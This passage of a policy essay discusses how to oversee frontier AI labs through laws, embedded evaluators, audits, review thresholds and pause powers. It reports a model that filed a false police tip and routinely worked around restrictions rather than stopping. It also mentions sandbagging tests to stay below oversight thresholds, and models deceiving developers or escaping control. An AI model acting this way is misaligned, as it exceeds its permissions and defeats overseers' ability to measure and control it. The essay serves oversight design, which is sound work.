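The main duties in the two state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales. A company with €50 billion in sales could face a European fine of €1.5 billion, or 3 percent. In the United States, damage to a company's reputation and the risk of a public lawsuit probably matter more than the fine.

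SB 53 makes voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Each large developer writes its own safety framework and can be fined for not following it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that can be fined for missing its own standard has a reason to write a vague or modest one, as Meta warned when the FTC cited gaps in its privacy program.

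The California law also protects employees who report serious dangers. This may reveal problems that a lab's official reports omit, because employees see internal models long before the public does. Officials also receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from a lab's internal use of its models, a subject that Transluce may study but may not fully report.

New York's law is similar. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York will put its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks.

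Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits could check whether a company follows its published framework, which readers can't tell from the document alone.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", a category that usually depends on how much computing went into training, must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can fine a company that refuses access. The companies' duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026. Companies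 have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The AI Act also leaves a gap where embedded evaluators would be most useful. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Commission can examine how a company managed the risks of a model it has released, but it has much less power over an experimental model that never leaves the lab.

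### Three proposals in Congress

No US federal law gives any official a general power to approve or stop a frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. States could keep their own stronger laws.

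The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As with the Bell companies' waivers, a slow decision would hold up safe and dangerous models alike. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models without setting binding federal safety standards, so officials might have to argue case by case about what counts as dangerous.

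The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would resemble bank examiners more than METR does, because the companies would not have invited them. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the summer of 2028.

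### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

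Anthropic described this and other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. The account came from the company's own investigation, so outsiders know about the cases that Anthropic found and chose to include.

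METR staff were working at Anthropic from 12 August, but they were measuring the speed of AI research, and evaluators admitted to study one question may miss other problems there. The six-person team that Anthropic announced on 15 October has a wider brief that includes incidents, so a later case would be a better test of whether embedded evaluators find incidents sooner.

California's 15-day rule would probably not have applied. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A false tip that did no harm is unlikely to qualify. The 15 days also run from the developer's discovery of an incident, so the law does not penalize a company for taking weeks to notice one. The SAFE AI draft would make labs liable for their models' actions,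 which would give them a financial reason to monitor those actions.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, without waiting for a regulator. The suspension keeps tests from interfering with real websites, but it also ends harmless tests and makes some evaluations less realistic, since many customers use Claude with internet access. It does not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the unintended actions took place. Anthropic can restore access whenever it chooses, whereas Wells Fargo needed an outside review and the Federal Reserve's consent before it could grow again.

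## Designing oversight that changes a lab's decisions

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each has also promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

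Whether these auditors change any decisions will depend on what triggers a review and how long it may take, who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor can stop and what it can publish, how compliance is measured, and when supervision ends. The companies and the government must settle each of these terms. The older cases offer evidence on all of them, although some of it is weaker for AI because AI differs from telephones and banks.

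### Which decisions to review

A lab's major decisions include starting a large training run, letting staff use a new model, giving AI agents wider access to its systems, and releasing a model. Suppose a lab makes 20 of these decisions a year, and two would cause serious harm if the lab went ahead without changing its plans.

Suppose a lab faces 20 decisions, two of them bad. Under Rule 1, outside reviewers examine all 20 for 12 weeks each and stop one of the bad ones. Under Rule 2, they examine only the five decisions above a stated threshold, for four weeks each, and stop the same bad one. Both rules reduce the share of bad decisions among those that go ahead from 10 percent (2 of 20) to about 5 percent (1 of 19), but the lab's projects wait a total of 240 decision-weeks under Rule 1 and 20 under Rule 2.

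That result depends on the threshold covering the bad decision. Suppose the threshold covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the bad decision is to let an older, smaller model edit the lab's monitoring software. Rule 2 still adds 20 decision-weeks of delay, but it doesn't stop the bad decision, so the share of bad decisions stays at 10 percent.

| | Decision-weeks of waiting | Bad decisions stopped if the catchable one is above the threshold | If it is below |
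|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: review all 20 for 12 weeks | 240 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 2: review the top 5 for 4 weeks | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 3: Rule 2, plus 3 of the other 15 at random | 32 | 1 | 0.2 on average |

Whether Rule 1's wider coverage is worth its cost depends on how much harm the bad decision would do. If each decision-week costs $5 million, Rule 1 costs $1.1 billion more than Rule 2. If the threshold has an even chance of missing the bad decision, Rule 1 is worthwhile only when that decision would do more than $2.2 billion of damage. If the threshold misses one time in ten, the figure rises to $11 billion. Few ordinary product faults do that much damage, but some of the disasters that AI researchers worry about would.

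Rule 3 is a compromise that requires little extra reviewing. It would catch a bad decision below the threshold only one time in five, but if there were one such decision every year, the random reviews would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one within five years. The overseer would then know that the threshold was in the wrong place. The repeat readings in the Gujarat pollution trial served a similar purpose.

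The Bell companies' decree was so broad that they needed permission to lease photocopiers. A lab's threshold for oversight should instead depend on what the lab is about to let a model do, such as act without human approval or change security settings. Computing power is easier to check but only loosely related to danger. Test scores are more closely related, but a model might deliberately do badly on a test to stay below the threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this sandbagging in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

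The threshold should also apply before internal use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under the SAFE AI draft now before Congress, government evaluators would test models before either internal or external deployment. An earlier House bill would instead require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' June report, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A lab could train, use and replace a model between audits.

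People can only write thresholds for dangers they have thought of, so some of the worst decisions may fall below any threshold. Random reviews help a little. An incident should also trigger a review, whatever the model's size. In July 2026 METR outlined what outsiders would need to ask and have access to when investigating an AI agent that had acted against human intent.

### How long a review may take

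The example assumed that reviewers learn as much in four weeks as in twelve, which is plausible only if they already know the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on a system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. At the second, auditors gather evidence themselves over several months. An auditor who was new to the company and arrived four weeks before a release could not do a second-level audit.

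Evaluators can do the slow part of oversight before anyone proposes a decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a lab's governance and security once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they arise, and automatically monitoring the parts that change fastest. In early 2026, METR similarly assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, independent of release dates. An embedded evaluator who has followed a project for months may need only a few weeks to judge its last step.

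A firm deadline for each review would avoid the delays the Bell companies faced, when some waivers took years. But a lab could then use up the review period by answering questions slowly. The overseer should therefore be able to pause the deadline while the lab owes documents, but only once per review, so that neither side can drag the process out.

Someone must also decide what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. If the lab can go ahead, an overworked reviewer can approve decisions just by not responding, but if the lab must wait, requests will queue up as the Bell companies' did. The default could depend on whether the lab can undo the decision. The release of a model that runs only on the lab's own computers could proceed, because the lab can withdraw it later, but the release of a model's files to the public should wait, because the lab cannot recall them.

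### Who picks and pays the overseer

Under the White House accord, each lab hires its own auditor, as Facebook did under its privacy orders. A system modeled on the Gujarat trial would instead charge labs a levy, have a public body assign the lead auditor by lottery, and pay a second team to repeat part of the audit.

Anthropic has proposed weaker requirements in a draft federal bill that Politico obtained in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring in more work. They want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, before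 the field grows much larger, and they would not let the audited company pay at all for the two highest levels of audit. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the lab, although many people who understand these systems hold some.

A lottery may have very few auditors to choose from. Financial auditors commonly treat a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that a firm auditing a handful of frontier labs could stay below that level. An auditor chosen at random from a longer list might be independent but unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Europe's central bank supervisor had a milder form of this problem, since it was fairer than the national supervisors but less well informed.

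Outsiders can also leak information between competing labs, and each outsider gives attackers another target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

For the next few years, then, the lottery should cover only groups with a proven record. Labs could reject a group for a stated conflict of interest, but not for its views. A lab's recent employees could still work as specialists on narrow tasks, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, under a lead auditor with no ties to the lab.

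The three bills now before Congress differ on whether the overseers should work for the government. Unlike the SAFE draft, the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because the arrangement divides power over AI. They would copy the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditors had depended too much on a few large clients, and AI auditors could do the same.

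### What overseers can stop

Microsoft knew that the plaintiffs could take a dispute to the judge, and it changed Windows Vista even though the technical committee monitoring its consent decree had no veto. Evaluators in a lab don't need a veto if they can quickly reach someone who has one.

Deciding how much danger would justify a stop is harder. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked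 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle than the 50-death limit. Suppose evaluators see a 2 percent chance that a model would help someone kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200, four times the draft's limit, but an official would struggle to persuade a court that the danger was imminent. The SAFE draft's sponsors say their own emergency power covers "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), wording that may raise the same problem.

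A better rule would require stronger evidence for longer pauses. Evaluators could pause one decision for four weeks by writing down a specific concern. A regulator could extend the pause to three months, and the government would have to convince a judge to extend it further. Weak evidence could then delay a product long enough for testing, but could not keep it off the market for years.

Overseers may still be tempted to prolong a pause, just as bank supervisors may be slow to lift a growth limit. Each pause should therefore end automatically unless someone renews it and gives reasons. The overseer should also publish how many pauses ended with no change to the project, since a high number would be a sign that the oversight was mostly causing delay.

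The SAFE draft's limits on how fast capabilities grow could also cover the inputs to model development. Hashim and colleagues think the draft could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An inspector can check computing power much as the Federal Reserve checked Wells Fargo's assets, but a limit on capabilities would require an agreed way to measure them. As at Wells Fargo, most of the safety benefit would depend on the conditions for lifting the limit.

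### What the public learns

Like HSBC and Facebook, labs have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, but readers can still learn how much of a conclusion rests on it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it saw a draft of an internal review, five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where this private evidence had affected its conclusions.

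Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its level of assurance and anything the lab refused to show the auditors. If the lab had no good reason to refuse, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. The lab's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report.

Overseers should also publish how many decisions they reviewed, how many of those changed, how long each review took, and how often the lab overruled them or refused them access. These figures would not help an attacker because they cover the review process rather than the technology.

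Publishing quarterly figures on a lab's decisions might help a competitor. A lab that makes 20 decisions a year may train only a few major models, so a single pause in the table could reveal that one of them was in trouble. Staff may also speak less freely if the published figures include their doubts. Publishing each lab's figures a year late would reduce these risks, since newer models would probably have replaced the ones involved, but the public would also learn of a careless lab a year late.

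### How to measure compliance

A lab can follow its own rules and still be dangerous if the rules are lax. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a lab follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation would control the risks. By then, Anthropic and the AI company G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

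In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding, government-written standards with mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. However, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, warns that premature rules can entrench ineffective policy, while waiting leaves serious risks unmanaged. It defends the law's compromise, in which companies design their own safety practices and officials verify their claims.

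Verification should test results, as Microsoft's technical committee did with the protocol documents. Reviewers in a lab could attack its safeguards, rerun its danger tests, and check that the model in use is the one that passed. This would be a second-level audit in the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues. Such an audit can catch carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice, but it could still miss deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues think the two higher levels, which could detect most concealment, are not yet feasible.

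A tester with no stopping rule can demand perfection, as Page and Childers accused the Microsoft committee of doing. A lab might then spend months on hundreds of small faults while its most dangerous one stayed open. The overseer and the lab should therefore rank kinds of faults by severity beforehand and agree on which ones must be fixed before a decision goes ahead. Brundage and colleagues also recommend writing down the questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing results, so that neither side can change them afterwards.

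### When supervision ends

Supervision under a decree or a prosecutor's agreement usually follows a violation, so it can end once the company has fixed the problem or the term has ended. A lab under safety supervision may have broken no law, and its next model will bring new risks, so it is more like a bank, which always has examiners.

Individual approvals can still expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and release method it covers, and lapse when any of these changes materially. There is no agreed definition of a material change for AI. If every small update cancelled a certificate, labs would always be waiting for a new one, but if small updates never did, certificates would soon describe models no longer in use.

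Each reporting duty should also lapse after, say, two years unless the overseer can show that it changed a decision or uncovered a risk. That would remove forms and meetings kept only out of habit. But two quiet years are weak evidence that oversight is unnecessary, since bank examiners also helped mainly in bad times. A lab's overseer should therefore be able to drop paperwork after a quiet period, while keeping its access and its power to pause a decision.

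### Where the old cases stop helping

The best evidence for supervision concerns frequent harms, but an AI disaster might happen once or never. If each of six labs had a 5 percent chance of disaster every year, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of them had one in five years. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that their overseers were any good.

Researchers can count near misses instead, a lesson Brundage and colleagues draw from aviation, where near misses often warn of later failures. Researchers could use later failures to check whether risky lending was a warning sign, but no one can yet check whether minor AI incidents predict disasters. A lab might therefore reduce its minor incidents without reducing its chance of a disaster.

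Oversight can also be too slow for AI. Microsoft took years to produce usable protocol documents, while Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A lab's management habits change more slowly than its models, so evidence about supervising organisations probably transfers better to AI labs than evidence about approving products.

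The antitrust decrees also differ from lab oversight in that they protected rivals, who were quick to complain when AT&T or Microsoft broke the terms. A lab's competitors cannot see that it has ignored a warning in its own test results, so the people most likely to report it are the lab's employees and embedded evaluators. The 1956 decree's best effect came from forcing AT&T to share its inventions, but forcing a lab to share a dangerous model would spread the danger.

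Finally, supervision may move the risk elsewhere, as some risky lending moved to smaller banks in Europe. Customers whom a supervised AI lab refuses might turn to a smaller company, a foreign one, or a model that anyone can download. If those alternatives are a year behind, supervision would delay the danger by about a year, which helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. Brundage and colleagues think checking an agreement between the United States and China might eventually require their highest level of audit, which would detect cheating even by a determined government.

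### Would supervision protect the largest labs?

Audit fees look small, at least for large companies, which critics often say are the only ones that can afford regulation. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit about $1 million or more, and the highest two levels several million dollars a year. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws would spend 0.2 percent of a year's revenue on a $1 million audit. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 5 percent on the same audit, which is a good reason to keep revenue or capability thresholds.

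Large labs could gain more from shaping the rules. AT&T's right to object to changes in its decree helped keep the Bell companies out of its markets, and a lab might likewise press for tests that it already passes. Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws. This is a reason to keep labs from choosing their rivals' standards, though it doesn't make Anthropic's proposals wrong.

Supervision could also slow safety work. The engineers who answer an auditor's questions are often the ones who would otherwise repair the safeguards, and a pause on a new model could hold up researchers who planned to study its dangers. Repairs that only tighten a safeguard should go ahead immediately and be reviewed afterwards. This exception would need a check that labs did not label ordinary upgrades as repairs, and the random sample in Rule 3 could provide it.

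However, a lab that fears a competitor will launch first may skip tests that its own safety staff want. A deadline that applies to every lab would reduce that pressure, so the same four-week wait could speed up safety work at one company while slowing it at another.

### Signs of caution in a lab

The most direct sign that a review matters is that the lab stopped or changed something because of it. To count such changes, a team would have to record its plan before the review, including what the model could do, who could use it and its safeguards. The overseer could then compare the plan with what the lab eventually did.

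| Measure | Review is making the lab cautious | Review is only causing delay |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed or stopped | Some, each for a recorded reason | Almost none over several years |
| Second team's check of a sample of approvals | Few serious risks missed | About as many as among unreviewed decisions |
| Old attacks repeated after repairs | They fail | They still work |
| Incidents | Staff or evaluators find them within days | Outsiders find them weeks later |
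| Time in review | Testing and redesign | Waiting in a queue |

Several of these figures would be misleading on their own. A team that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs, so that the reviewers' changes look significant but don't affect what it wanted to do. A lab with good judgment may submit few bad plans, leaving reviewers little to stop. The second team's check guards against both problems, provided its members don't know which plans the first team approved or changed.

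Written reviews are easier to count than decisions, and there is already a small example. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it issued an original and an updated review of the February report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to change the public text accordingly. Each pair of reviews came with an appendix listing the differences, which makes it possible to trace how outsiders influenced what Anthropic wrote. A similar record of what Anthropic planned and then did would be much better evidence of caution.

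A lab that makes twenty major decisions a year has too few for a randomized trial, but it may make hundreds of smaller ones, such as whether to let an agent use a new tool. It could randomly assign half of these to full review and the rest to a short checklist, while an independent team counted the unsafe actions that followed in each group. The comparison would show whether full review prevented more unsafe actions than the checklist, though the results would not apply directly to a major release.

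Harmless projects that teams never propose are the hardest thing to observe. Evaluators could ask teams every six months, in confidence, which projects they had dropped because of the reviews. If another lab later carried out one of those projects without causing harm, the decision to drop it would probably count as a chilling effect of the reviews.
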